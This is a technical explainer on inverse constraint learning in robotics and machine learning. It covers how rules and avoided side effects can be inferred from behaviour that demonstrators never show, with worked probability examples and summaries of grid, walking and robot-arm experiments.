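# Inferring unstated constraints and avoided side effects from what demonstrators never do

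## What missing behaviour can be evidence of

Inverse constraint learning is a family of methods in machine learning and robotics for inferring the rules someone obeys from recordings of how they carry out a task. Much of the evidence is what the person never does, because obeying a rule against an act leaves no event in the recording. Engineers want these methods because many rules are hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of merging on a highway, where the right distance to the next car depends on speed, traffic and weather. Few drivers could state that rule exactly, but recordings of careful drivers reflect it.

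A behaviour can be missing from the record for reasons other than a prohibition. Suppose a household robot learns from many recordings of a cook and never sees her put a metal pan in the microwave. She may be following a rule against it. She may have little to gain, because the hob heats a pan just as well. Her recipes may never call for reheating anything. The pan may be too large to fit. Or someone may have deleted the recordings in which a pan sparked in the microwave. The remaining recordings could look the same in all five cases, but only in the first is there a prohibition for the robot to learn.

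Children learning a language face a similar problem. English speakers say "she told him the story" but hardly ever "she explained him the story", and adults seldom correct a child who tries it. Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, separates three possible reasons for a missing phrase: the grammar may not allow it (permission), speakers may have had no occasion to express that meaning (opportunity), or they may have preferred another form (choice). The same division applies to the cook.

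### Tasks, rewards and constraints

A demonstration is a recorded run of a task by a person or agent whose behaviour the learner takes as a model. Researchers usually describe the task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of the possible states of the world, the actions available in each state, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, and a numerical reward for how well each step serves the task. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in one run. In the kitchen, a state might record where the pan is and how warm the food is, and the reward might count hot meals and subtract minutes spent.

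The learner normally starts from a nominal model, meaning the task and its reward before any unknown constraint is added. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a general model of cars that allows speeds up to 500 km/h and accelerations up to 12 m/s². On a particular road, the law may forbid speeds above 100 km/h, and a particular car's engine may manage no more than 4 m/s². If that car is driven lawfully, recordings of it will exceed neither limit, and Scobee and Sastry count both as constraints. An inferred constraint can therefore be either a rule or a physical limit of the demonstrator. The difference hardly matters to a learner driving the same car, but a learner with a stronger engine would inherit an acceleration limit it doesn't need.

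A hard constraint is a rule that certain states or actions must never occur. A soft constraint limits how much or how often something may occur, on average or with some probability. The usual notation for both gives each step a nonnegative cost and requires the expected total cost not to exceed a threshold ε. If ε is zero, the constraint is hard, because any chance of a step with a positive cost breaks it. If ε is above zero, some of these steps can be acceptable as long as the expected total cost stays within ε.

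To notice that something is missing, the learner also needs an idea of what the demonstrator would have done without the constraint. The common assumption is that demonstrators are noisily rational: they choose better options with exponentially higher probability, but not always the best one. For a task without chance events, the probability of a trajectory ξ with total reward R(ξ) is

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Σ exp(βR(ξ′)),

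where the sum runs over every trajectory open to the demonstrator and β sets how closely the choices follow the reward. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows the demonstrator approaches a perfect optimiser. With β = 1, a trajectory worth three points less than the best one occurs about a twentieth as often. Under this assumption every permitted option has some chance of occurring, which is why a long absence can begin to look like a rule.

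Inverse constraint learning looks for constraints that would explain demonstrated behaviour, usually given a known reward. Liu and colleagues illustrate a common procedure with a walk across a grid. The learner plans its best route to the goal. If the expert took a different route, the learner forbids a region that its own route crosses but the expert never entered, then plans again, and repeats this until the two routes agree. But forbidding every square that the expert never entered would reproduce the expert's route equally well. Several sets of constraints can fit the same demonstrations, and more recordings of the same kind may never single out the true one. Researchers call this a lack of identifiability. A common remedy is to prefer the smallest set of constraints that explains the behaviour.

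### Why a learned reward can miss a prohibition

An older approach, inverse reinforcement learning, infers only a reward. It would explain the cook's behaviour as a strong dislike of metal in microwaves. A penalty and a prohibition can fit the same recordings but lead to different behaviour later.

Liu and colleagues show this with two routes. The short route passes through a certain state and earns a reward of 10, while the detour avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the detour. A learner could conclude that the state is forbidden, or that entering it carries a penalty of, say, 1.5, which reduces the short route's reward to 8.5. If the detour then becomes slower and earns only 8, a learner that inferred a prohibition still takes it, but one that inferred the 1.5 penalty switches to the short route. A penalty above 2 would have kept the learner on the detour, but the demonstrations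 give no reason to choose one that large, because any penalty above 1 explains a perfectly rational expert's choices.

Soft constraints cause a deeper problem, which *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) states as two propositions. Imagine a rule that drivers may use a shortcut on at most half their trips, and a driver who uses it on exactly half. A reward alone can make this behaviour optimal only if the shortcut and the main road are equally good, but then using the shortcut on every trip, which breaks the rule, is also optimal. The first proposition is that in some tasks every reward inferred from a demonstration also makes some rule-breaking behaviour optimal. The second is that there may not be a single penalty that explains the behaviour of several demonstrators. If one driver gains 1 point from the shortcut and another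 gains 5, and each uses it on half their trips, the penalty would have to be exactly 1 for the first driver and exactly 5 for the second. In the paper's driving simulation, policies learned through inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes, which also lowered the reward, but disregarded speed limits and safe distances when these conflicted with the reward.

Researchers disagree about whether explicit constraints are worth the trouble. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the known task reward and learn a penalty on top of it. They prove that for a broad class of cost functions this solves the same optimisation problem as the more complicated constraint methods, and it performed as well or better on a set of simulated control tasks. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference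 in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also find the penalty easier to learn, with a bound on the number of samples that is lower by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², where γ is the weight given to each later step relative to the one before; at γ = 0.9 that is a factor of 100. But they prove that a change in the reward or in the workings of the environment can cancel the learned penalty, whereas a learned cost function still works wherever the critical states and actions stay the same. The argument for learning constraints is therefore strongest when the learner will face tasks that the demonstrator did not.

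### How much an absence is worth

The basic calculation compares two hypotheses. Under the first, a rule forbids the act and the demonstrator always obeys it. Under the second there is no rule, and the demonstrator would perform the act with probability p at each opportunity, meaning each occasion on which she could have done it. Suppose there were n independent opportunities and the act never occurred. A fully obeyed rule gives that record probability 1. Without a rule, each opportunity passes without the act with probability 1−p, so the whole record has probability (1−p)^n. The absence therefore favours the rule by a factor of

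1/(1−p)^n.

If p = 0.05, ten opportunities give a factor of about 1.7, which is very little evidence, and a hundred give about 169. With no opportunities, the factor is exactly 1, however many hours of recordings there are.

How much this should raise the learner's confidence in a rule depends on how plausible the rule was beforehand. If the prior probability is 1%, the odds start at 1 to 99. Multiplying by 169 gives odds of about 1.7 to 1, or a posterior probability of about 63%. Counting cases gives the same figure. If 10 of 1,000 acts are forbidden and each act has 100 opportunities, the recordings will lack all 10 forbidden acts and, by chance, about 6 of the 990 permitted ones. About 63% of the missing acts are therefore forbidden. A robot that treated every missing act as forbidden would be wrong about the other 6, so a factor of 169 does not rule out false prohibitions. It would take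 147 opportunities to raise the posterior to 95%.

The rival explanations of the cook's behaviour each change one of the terms in this calculation:

| Situation | Effect on the calculation | Factor in favour of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| She would use the microwave for the pan now and then if allowed | p = 0.05, n = 100 | 169 |
| She has little to gain | p falls to 0.001, n = 100 | 1.1 |
| The recipes never lead to the microwave | n = 0 | 1 |
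| The pan does not fit | n = 0 | 1 |
| Someone deleted nine in ten of the recordings that showed the act | p falls to about 0.005 in those that remain, n = 100 | 1.7 |

#### Little to gain

The probability p measures how much the demonstrator gave up by holding back. *When Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, a psychological study of how people learn from missing events, uses Bayesian reasoning to derive the same principle, that an absence should count for more the less expected it is. For a perfectly rational expert, the principle becomes all or nothing. Yue and colleagues show that if an action the expert never takes would have earned more than the expert's own behaviour, it must violate a constraint, because otherwise the expert would have taken it. If it would have earned no more, no constraint is needed to explain its absence. When the demonstrator is only noisily rational, the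 strength of the evidence falls between these extremes.

The learner usually does not know p, which weakens the evidence. Zhao compares a known rate with one that is uncertain but stays fixed within a setting. If the cook's rate is known to be 5%, a hundred absences give the factor of 169. If 5% is only the average of a broad range of possible rates (a Beta distribution with parameters 1 and 19), the same absences give a factor of about 6, because they also suggest that this cook seldom microwaves anything. Ten cooks with ten opportunities each, whose rates vary independently over the same range, give a factor of about 69, assuming that one rule would bind them all. Adding demonstrators can therefore strengthen the evidence more than recording one person for longer.

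#### No opportunity

Counting n requires knowing what the demonstrator could have done, which a learner can easily get wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she never noticed the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts. In one of the paper's simulations, a person considered only routes that ended at a goal, and so demonstrated one that crossed lava. The robot assumed that the person had considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava without reaching the goal, and it learned a badly wrong reward. Some mistakes of this kind cancel out on average, but Freedman and colleagues found that in the worst cases the robot learned the opposite of what it should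 have.

The inference also depends on what the learner counts as an occasion. Suppose speakers use a permitted phrase on 21% of all occasions. Zhao points out that the meaning may come up 35% of the time, with speakers choosing the phrase in 60% of those cases, or it may come up 70% of the time, with speakers choosing it in 30%. Counts of the phrase alone cannot distinguish these possibilities, no matter how much data there is, but a record of when the meaning came up can. Similarly, a robot that notes when the cook had cold food in a metal pan next to a working microwave can much better judge whether the cook is avoiding the microwave than one that only counts hours of cooking.

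#### Missing recordings

Deleted recordings affect the result even when p and n are right for the kitchen itself. In the table's last row, 1,000 original recordings with one opportunity each would include 50 that show the act. Deleting 45 of those 50 leaves 5 among the remaining 955 recordings. If someone deletes all 50, the act is certain to be absent with or without a rule, so the factor is 1.

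People seem to allow for this when they know how a sample was chosen. Hayes, Banner and colleagues (2019), in *Selective sampling and inductive inference*, showed participants 20 small birds that all had an invented property, "plaxium blood". Some participants learned that the scientists had sampled only small birds, and others that the scientists had kept only animals that tested positive. Large birds with plaxium blood could have appeared only in the second kind of sample, so their absence is evidence only in that case. Across four experiments, people extended the property to other animals less readily when the sample consisted of animals that had tested positive, although the birds they saw were identical.

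### Where methods get p and n

Learning methods differ mainly in how they estimate these two quantities. Scobee and Sastry use the nominal reward to estimate p, the probability that an unconstrained demonstrator would break a candidate rule during one run, and set n to the number of recorded runs. They then choose the rule that makes the demonstrations most likely, which is called maximum-likelihood constraint inference. In *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026) learn a model of how the system moves from the demonstrations, and use that model to generate nearby runs that would have earned more reward. A near-perfect optimiser would have taken such a run if it could, so p is close to 1 and even a few demonstrations are useful evidence, provided the model is right about what was possible.

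When demonstrators want different things, no single p is correct for all of them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (Shah, Lisowska and colleagues, 2026) estimates each expert's preferences together with the constraints they all share. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) instead increases n by generating further demonstrations chosen to be informative about the constraint. Research on side effects, which are changes the task did not call for, extends the reasoning from what people did to what they left intact, such as a vase still standing in a room someone has used for months.

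## People walking around an obstacle: choosing the most likely constraint

Maximum-likelihood constraint inference began with Scobee and Sastry. Earlier techniques could list the regions a hidden constraint might occupy, but had no principled way to identify the most likely one. Scobee and Sastry rank the candidates by how much each would raise the probability of the recorded behaviour. They tried this on a simulated grid and on recordings of volunteers walking around an obstacle on the floor.

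*Approaches to Safety in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee, 2020) uses demonstrations as evidence to avoid a limitation of an earlier method in the same dissertation. That method asked people to judge a robot while it worked, and it learned where they saw danger only when they already thought the robot was behaving unsafely. Recordings of safe, successful runs provide information about the same limits without anyone having to watch a robot approach them.

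### How a constraint changes the probability of a recording

The derivation starts from the formula for noisily rational demonstrators, which divides exp(βR(ξ)) by its sum over every trajectory available to the demonstrator. Scobee and Sastry absorb β into the reward and call the sum Z.

Suppose a constraint C rules out some of those trajectories. Their probability falls to zero and they drop out of the sum, which leaves

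Z(C) = Σ exp(R(ξ′)), taken over the trajectories that obey C.

Because Z(C) is smaller than Z, every remaining trajectory becomes more probable. For N independent demonstrations, the probability of the whole set is

P(D | C) = exp(R(ξ₁) + … + R(ξ_N)) / Z(C)^N,

provided that no demonstration breaks C. If even one does, the probability is zero.

The learner knows the task reward and already has the recordings, so the rewards in the numerator are the same for every candidate and only Z(C) varies. The most likely constraint is therefore the one with the smallest Z(C) among those that every demonstration obeys. If all constraints were equally plausible beforehand, it is also the most probable given the recordings.

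A constraint C makes Z(C) small by ruling out trajectories that are likely under the nominal model. If an unconstrained demonstrator would break C with probability p in a single run, then Z(C) = (1−p)Z, and adding C multiplies the likelihood of the N recordings by 1/(1−p)^N. This is the same as the basic calculation, except that p now comes from the reward.

The result depends strongly on p. For example, suppose there are four ways across a room, and all ten recorded walkers went round the left or right side.

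| Route | Reward | exp(reward) | Expected share with no constraint | Walkers | Likelihood if the learner forbids it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight across | −2 | 0.1353 | 57.6% | 0 | about 5,300 times higher |
| Round the left | −3 | 0.0498 | 21.2% | 5 | zero |
| Round the right | −3 | 0.0498 | 21.2% | 5 | zero |
| Along the walls | −10 | 0.00005 | 0.02% | 0 | about 1.002 times higher |

None of the ten walkers went straight across or followed the walls. Without a constraint, more than half of walkers should go straight across, and the chance that none of ten would is about 1 in 5,300. Hardly anyone would follow the walls even without a constraint, so the fact that nobody did is almost no evidence of one.

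The factor of 5,300 depends on the reward assumed for the straight route, and an error of three points in that reward can make weak evidence look overwhelming. If the route were unpleasant for some reason missing from the model, and its true reward were −5, the factor would be about 1.9.

### Searching without forbidding everything

Forbidding both the straight route and the wall route raises the likelihood by a factor of about 5,350, slightly more than forbidding the straight route alone. Any further ban on something unseen can only shrink Z(C), and the likelihood has no penalty for a ban that no demonstration breaks. Scobee and Sastry point out that a search over all possible constraints will therefore always forbid every state and action absent from the recordings, so a robot that obeyed the result could do only what it had already seen.

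One remedy is to allow only constraints from a prepared library of plausible ones. Another is to penalise larger constraints. Liu and colleagues formulate this as maximising log P(removed) − α|C|, where P(removed) is the expected probability of the trajectories that the constraint C rules out, |C| is the number of items in C, and α is the penalty per item. But the number of possible combinations grows exponentially, and a grid of 81 cells has about 2.4 × 10²⁴ subsets.

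Scobee and Sastry instead add one simple constraint at a time. Each candidate forbids a single state, a single action or a single feature, which is a property that several states or actions may share, such as the colour of a floor tile. The algorithm runs as follows:

1. Compute the behaviour expected under the constraints found so far, starting with none.
2. For each candidate that no demonstration breaks, compute the share of expected runs that would break it at least once.
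3. Take the candidate with the largest share.
4. Check how much closer it brings the expected behaviour to the demonstrations. If the improvement exceeds a threshold, add the candidate and return to step 1. Otherwise stop.

The standard algorithm for this kind of model counts total visits, so a walker who stayed on one tile for five steps would count five times, although forbidding the tile removes only one run. The algorithm therefore had to be changed to match the words "at least once" in step 2.

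This greedy procedure may not find the best combination of constraints, but it is guaranteed to remove a minimum share of the probability that the best combination would. Choosing constraints to remove the most probability is an instance of the maximum coverage problem, in which one picks a fixed number of sets to cover as much as possible. After i picks, the greedy choice has removed at least 1 − ((i−1)/i)^i of what the best i candidates could remove. That is 100% for one pick, 75% for two, about 70% for three, and never less than 63%. The bound applies only to the amount of probability removed, not to whether the constraints are real, so forbidding a popular tile that anyone may use counts as a success if the recordings happen to miss that tile.

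#### When to stop

The threshold in step 4 applies to the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is

Σ P_D(ξ) ln(P_D(ξ) / P_C(ξ)),

where P_D(ξ) is the share of demonstrations that follow trajectory ξ and P_C(ξ) is the share the current model expects. It is zero when the two match. Scobee and Sastry prefer it to the likelihood of the whole set, which changes with the number of demonstrations even if each is equally probable.

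In the example with four routes, forbidding the straight route lowers the divergence by 0.858. Forbidding the wall route afterwards lowers it by another 0.0005. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry chose, the algorithm adds the first constraint and stops before adding the second.

Under these formulas, adding a constraint lowers the divergence by −ln(1−p), so a threshold of 0.1 admits a candidate only if more than 9.5% of the expected runs would break it. This test does not depend on the number of demonstrations. The algorithm will accept a candidate with p = 0.1 after a single demonstration, when adding it raises the likelihood by a factor of only 1.1, but will still reject one with p = 0.05 after a thousand demonstrations, when the factor is about 10²².

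More demonstrations also make it less likely that a permitted candidate stays unseen. For a permitted tile right at the 9.5% limit, the chance that no demonstration touches it is 37% with ten demonstrations and about 1 in 22,000 with a hundred.

### A grid with known constraints

Scobee and Sastry first tested the algorithm on a simulated task whose constraints they knew. Agents crossed a 9-by-9 grid from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right, moving up, down, sideways or diagonally, with a reward that favoured short paths. Some cells produced a "green" or "blue" feature. The true task constrained features, actions and states, but the nominal model included none of these constraints.

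From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm selected a feature, then an action, then a state to constrain, all in agreement with the true constraints. It missed the ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move even if it were allowed. For the same reason, missing the ban has little effect on this task. It would matter if a robot applied the learned constraints to a new task with the goal in the top-left corner, where the forbidden move would be the obvious one.

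They then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations, averaging the results of ten random draws for each setting. The false positive rate, meaning the share of selected constraints that were not real, rose as the threshold fell and dropped as the number of demonstrations grew. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the model matched the recordings closely even though many of its constraints were false, so a good fit to the demonstrations did not indicate that the constraints were correct.

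Later grid experiments show the same pattern. *Learning Behavioral Soft Constraints from Demonstrations* (2022) placed six constrained states at random and found that false positives fell sharply with more demonstrations. Shah and colleagues keep the greedy search and a closely related stopping rule, but also learn the rewards. In their tests, false positives were most common with a single demonstration, and the highest of four thresholds produced the fewest. Across 50 simulated datasets, about 87% of the states their method forbade were truly forbidden, and it found about 95% of the truly forbidden states. The states it wrongly forbade included ordinary tiles that no expert had visited.

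All these demonstrators were programs that chose routes by roughly the rule the learner assumed. People may not.

### Sixteen volunteers

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on recordings of 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle to a fixed goal. They divided the floor into one-foot squares and converted each path into a sequence of squares. The algorithm could forbid only squares, since nothing restricted how the volunteers moved.

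The nominal reward came from recordings of people crossing the same space without the obstacle, so the baseline included ordinary walking habits, at least as far as a reward based on distance can express them. This is a better baseline than a reward guessed by an engineer because it lets the analysis focus on what changed when the obstacle was added.

The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the floor. It did not mark every square the obstacle covered, but the marked squares made paths through the others unlikely. It also marked three free squares. A lower threshold would have marked more of the obstacle but risked marking more free squares.

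Chance could explain such errors. If each volunteer had contributed one run, and a free square lay on 10% of expected paths, all 16 would have missed it about 19% of the time. Habit could also contribute, because walkers usually leave some room around an obstacle, and a model that counts only distance would treat that margin as part of the obstacle. For a robot guiding a wheelchair, three extra squares might slightly lengthen the path or, in a narrow corridor, block the only way through.

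Dividing the floor into squares works for walkers because they can step from any square to its neighbour. A grid works less well for a swinging pendulum, which cannot suddenly enter the cell behind it when moving fast. *Discretizing Dynamics for Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference* (Stocking, McPherson and colleagues, 2021) briefly simulates the motion from the centre of each cell and records every candidate region it crosses. With 100 candidate regions and suitable settings, the true one was typically among the five most likely after nine demonstrations. For tasks with too many states to divide this way, *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2020) keeps the likelihood but replaces the list of forbidden cells with a neural network.

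The method also favours larger regions. More of the expected runs pass through a larger region, so its p is higher and the lack of visits to it in the recordings looks more significant. Stocking and colleagues therefore recommend candidates of equal size. The same bias favours features over single states, since forbidding a colour may remove ten tiles at once. Unless a demonstration contradicts the broader rule, the method will often choose it.

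### Many candidates, some missing by chance

An algorithm that examines many candidates will find some that are missing from the demonstrations by chance. Suppose a task offers 1,000 permitted options, and a demonstrator uses each with probability 5% at each of 50 opportunities. The chance that a particular option never appears is 0.95⁵⁰, about 7.7%, so about 77 of the 1,000 permitted options will be missing on average.

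Each of those absences favours a rule by a factor of 13, which would be fairly strong evidence for a single option chosen in advance. But if the task also contains 10 options that really are forbidden, the recordings will lack about 87 options in total, and only about 11% of those will be forbidden. Reducing the average number of permitted options that never appear to one takes 135 opportunities.

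The average of 77 holds whether or not the options depend on each other, and in practice they often do. If nobody takes a particular corridor, every tile along it is missing from the demonstrations, so one demonstrator's preference can create a block of false prohibitions. Another demonstrator who likes the corridor can remove them all.

Choosing the likeliest candidate first does not solve this problem, because the algorithm gives all 77 absences the same weight as a real prohibition with the same p. Raising the threshold can help. If each opportunity is one run, a threshold of 0.1 rejects all 77 immediately, since 5% is below the limit of 9.5%. At a threshold of 0.05, the limit drops to 4.9% and the algorithm starts to accept them. But the 0.1 threshold also rejects any real prohibition that unconstrained demonstrators would break in only 5% of runs. More demonstrations would not change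 that, because the stopping rule does not depend on how many there are.

Stocking and colleagues address the gap by combining the likelihood factor with a prior probability, as in the example of the cook. For the four routes and a prior of 1%, the probability of a ban on the straight route rises to about 98%, while the probability of a ban on the wall route stays at 1%. Unlike the KL threshold, this method takes account of the number of runs. But they assume that there is at most one constraint, and that any constraint is the one the search found. Calculating probabilities for every possible combination of constraints soon becomes impractical, so their probability is most useful for checking a single finding.

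### Recordings that leave out failures

Even a careful demonstrator can violate a constraint by accident. If someone discards that recording, the remaining ones misrepresent both the demonstrator's choices and the risks. For tasks with chance outcomes, Scobee and Sastry assume that people normally select only the demonstrations that ended without a violation.

Suppose a walker can pass a pool along its edge, with a 20% chance of falling in, or take a dry path with no such risk. The walker takes each route 50 times. Ten of the walks along the edge end in the pool, and someone deletes those recordings. The 90 surviving recordings show 40 walks along the edge, all without a fall, and 50 on the path, a split of 44% to 56%.

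Scobee and Sastry's correction fits the model to these surviving recordings. It removes the transitions into the pool and divides the probability of each remaining outcome by 0.8, so a safe arrival becomes certain. It also multiplies the probability of choosing the edge by 0.8 before rescaling, which reproduces the 44%. Without this step, a learner would predict that half the recordings follow the edge and could infer from the shortfall that something there was off limits.

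Scobee and Sastry stress that the corrected probabilities describe only what the recordings show. A robot that planned with them would treat the edge as perfectly safe. Planning requires the original 20%, which successful recordings alone cannot supply.

The treatment also relies on filtering out every fall, because a single missed one gives the true constraint a likelihood of zero, and the algorithm can then never select it. Scobee and Sastry describe this as a limitation when nobody has labelled the runs as successes or failures.

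### Chance outcomes and tolerated risk

The basic formula also handles chance badly, because it weights whole trajectories by the reward they turn out to earn, as if demonstrators could choose their luck. Suppose they can take a certain reward of −3 or a gamble that pays 0 or −10 with equal probability. The gamble is worse on average, at −5. But if the learner weights each outcome by its probability times exp(reward), the lucky outcome dominates, and the model predicts that demonstrators will gamble about 91% of the time.

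*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) replaces this with a model based on causal entropy, in which each choice depends only on what the demonstrator knows at that moment. The probability of an action rises exponentially with its expected value. For the same choice, the gamble has a probability of about 12% under this model. The choice of model greatly affects how strongly an absence suggests a constraint. If ten people decline the gamble, the evidence favours a ban by a factor of about 27 billion under the first model and about 3.6 under the second.

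When outcomes are random, a complete ban on entering a state may also be too strict, because a person walking beside a pool always runs some risk of falling in. McPherson and colleagues therefore give each constrained state x a risk tolerance ψ(x) and allow an action only if its probability of leading directly to x is at most ψ(x). A tolerance of 0 forbids any risk, and a tolerance of 1 imposes no constraint.

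The learner sets this tolerance partly from the demonstrations. If the riskiest step anyone took had a 4% chance of ending in the pool, the learner chooses 4%, the lowest value that rules out no recorded step. It chooses a higher value if 4% would leave the demonstrator with no permitted action in some neighbouring state. The lowest allowable tolerance always gives the highest likelihood, for the same reason that the unrestricted search forbids everything unseen. Someone who would have accepted a 10% risk but never faced one will therefore look more cautious than they are.

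McPherson and colleagues tested the method with 100 simulated demonstrations on a grid with eight directions of movement. Each move had a 10% chance of slipping in one of the other seven directions. They set the tolerance at 0.25 for every constrained cell. An agent could therefore walk past such a cell, with about a 1.4% chance of slipping into it, but could not head straight for it.

By the fifth pick, the algorithm had recovered the true constraints in the area the demonstrations covered. The sixth pick was a false constraint on the boundary of that area, and true constraints beyond it were still undiscovered. The likelihood gains had already dropped off after the fourth pick, which suggests a stopping rule could have prevented the error. The experiment fixed the tolerance in advance, so it does not show how well the method recovers an unknown tolerance.

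### Rules about order

Some rules depend on what happened earlier. For example, a mobile robot may cross a road only after the traffic light has turned green. A learner that looks only for forbidden places will see the demonstrators on the crossing and conclude that the crossing is permitted. A ban there has zero likelihood, so more recordings will not reveal the rule.

Cho, Jang and Park (2025), in *ILCL*, infer such rules in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always", "eventually" and "until". In one of their navigation tasks, a robot must always avoid red regions, and must avoid blue ones until it has reached green. They alternate between two steps. First they search for a formula that every demonstration satisfies but that the learner's own earlier runs break as often as possible. Then they train a new policy to earn as much reward as it can while obeying that formula.

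The method finds formulas with a genetic algorithm, which swaps and alters parts of existing candidates and keeps those that score best. The policy also needs memory, so Cho and colleagues add to each state a record of how far the rule has progressed, such as whether the robot has reached green. Being in a blue region before reaching green is then a different state from being there afterwards, and the learner can forbid one without the other.

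Temporal logic worsens the problem of having many candidate constraints. Each state in the navigation task is described by ten numbers. Combining these in just the five simplest forms that Cho and colleagues start from gives 860 possible formulas, before fitting distances or nesting one rule inside another. The method starts from a subset of these formulas and penalises long ones.

Cho and colleagues compared the learned rules with the true ones by taking an example from each task and examining 1,000 runs that obeyed the learned rule.

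| Task | True rule | Demonstrations | Runs that broke the true rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red, and avoid blue until reaching green | 20 | 1.3% |
| Navigation | Visit red, green and blue in that order | 20 | 18.5% |
| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 100 | 0% |
| Inserting a peg in a shallow hole | Keep the peg in contact with the hole after tilting it, and with the gripper until it is fully in | 100 | 11.2% |

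In the first task, the true rule required a distance of more than 0.25 from blue regions, and the learned rule required more than 0.267. Any minimum distance up to the closest approach in the demonstrations would have fitted the demonstrations equally well. The learned rule therefore wrongly forbids a thin band around the blue regions, much like the free squares around the walkers' obstacle.

Results were weaker when a newly trained policy had to apply the rules in unfamiliar settings. The method still broke the true rule less often than the five alternatives that Cho and colleagues tested. Four of those broke it in more than 85.9% of runs, and the fifth did better at wiping but often failed to leave the starting point. On the peg task, the new method broke the rule in 63.3% of runs, but most violations were slight, and a run counted as a violation even if the policy broke the rule only for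 a moment. Cho and colleagues also attribute part of the failure rate to the training procedure, which can allow small violations in exchange for reward. A policy can therefore break a rule often even when the learner has inferred it fairly accurately.

Cho and colleagues also used the learned peg rule on a real robot arm. The demonstrations covered holes tilted by at most 10 degrees, but the arm inserted pegs into holes tilted by 25, 60 and 90 degrees after about four hours of further training for each angle. This shows that the rule can work on physical equipment, though they report no success rate for these trials.

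## Cheaper routes that experts did not take

A noisily rational demonstrator may pass up a good route by chance, so ranking constraints by likelihood usually takes many demonstrations. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) instead assumes that the demonstrator is optimal, so a single demonstration can be enough to reveal a prohibition.

Their learner is given the cost that the demonstrator minimises, such as distance or time, as well as how the system moves, the limits on its controls, and the start and goal. Suppose it finds a trajectory that satisfies the known constraints and costs less than the demonstration. An optimal demonstrator would have taken that trajectory if it were permitted, so the trajectory must contain at least one forbidden state.

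### A grid worked by hand

An example room has rows A to C and columns 1 to 4. A step sideways, up or down is 1 unit long, and a diagonal one is about 1.41. An expert makes three trips.

- **From B1 to B4.** The expert goes through A2 and A3, at a cost of 3.83. The only cheaper route runs straight through B2 and B3 and costs 3. At least one of those two cells is forbidden, but the learner cannot tell which.
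- **From A2 to C2.** The expert goes through B1, at a cost of 2.83. The only cheaper route runs straight down through B2 and costs 2. The expert has stood on A2 and C2, so B2 must be the forbidden cell.
- **From A3 to C3.** The expert walks straight through B3, so B3 is permitted.

Each trip reduces the number of possible sets of forbidden cells:

| Trips seen | Sets left, using only the visited cells | Sets left, also using cheaper routes |
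|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| 1 | 256 | 192 |
| 2 | 128 | 64 |
| 3 | 32 | 16 |

The last 16 sets differ only in the four corners. Any route through a corner would be shorter without it, because the cells before and after the corner are next to each other. So no trip could show that a corner is forbidden, although a trip that started or ended there would show that it is permitted.

Chou and colleagues did the same on a 5-by-5 grid with a U-shaped forbidden region, starting from about 33.6 million possible sets. After four demonstrations, the visited cells alone left 256 sets, and adding the cheaper routes left 3. More data would not have separated those three, because two cells were still in doubt and no task had a cheaper route that crossed only one of them.

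### Sampling routes and assigning blame

A robot arm or a car has too many possible trajectories to list, so the 2018 method samples them with hit-and-run. It starts from the demonstration, picks a random direction in the space of trajectories, and moves a random distance that way, keeping the trajectory cheaper than the demonstration and within the known constraints. Repeating this from each new trajectory samples the cheaper trajectories evenly in the long run.

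A long trajectory is weak evidence on its own. If it crosses 12 cells and only its start and goal are known to be permitted, it rules out 1 in 1,024 of the possible sets of forbidden cells. The method therefore also resamples short pieces of a demonstration and leaves the rest fixed. If only one point has moved, that point must be forbidden, and the sample can rule out half of the sets.

An integer program, which is an optimisation problem whose unknowns are whole numbers, then combines the evidence. Each cell z gets a value O(z), which is 1 if the cell is forbidden and 0 if it is permitted. The program requires that

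Σ O(z) = 0 over the cells of each demonstration, and

Σ O(z) ≥ 1 over the cells of each cheaper trajectory.

Many solutions usually fit the data. To find cells that are certainly forbidden, the learner sets one cell to 0 and checks whether any solution remains. If none does, that cell is forbidden in every solution that fits the data. Repeating this for each unvisited cell gives a guaranteed subset of the forbidden region. In the hand-worked grid, the second trip adds B2 to this subset.

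The guarantee weakens when a vehicle moves continuously and the learner checks its position only at intervals. A sampled path may cut through the obstacle between two checks and also pass through a permitted cell that no demonstration has visited. The program then attributes the violation to the unvisited cell. In a simulated car experiment, Chou and colleagues found cells outside the obstacle that their method had wrongly marked as certainly forbidden. A later demonstration through such a cell would show that the cell is permitted.

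### Why the interior stays unknown

The paper's learnability theorem shows that if the system moves at most a distance Δx in one step, the learner can be certain only about forbidden states within Δx of the region's boundary, however many demonstrations it sees. To conclude that one state on a trajectory is forbidden, the learner must know that all the others are permitted, including those just before and after it. The forbidden state is therefore at most one step from a permitted state. If a robot moves half a metre per step and must avoid a pool, the learner could identify at most the outer half-metre of the pool as forbidden. For continuous motion, the learner can be certain only about the boundary itself.

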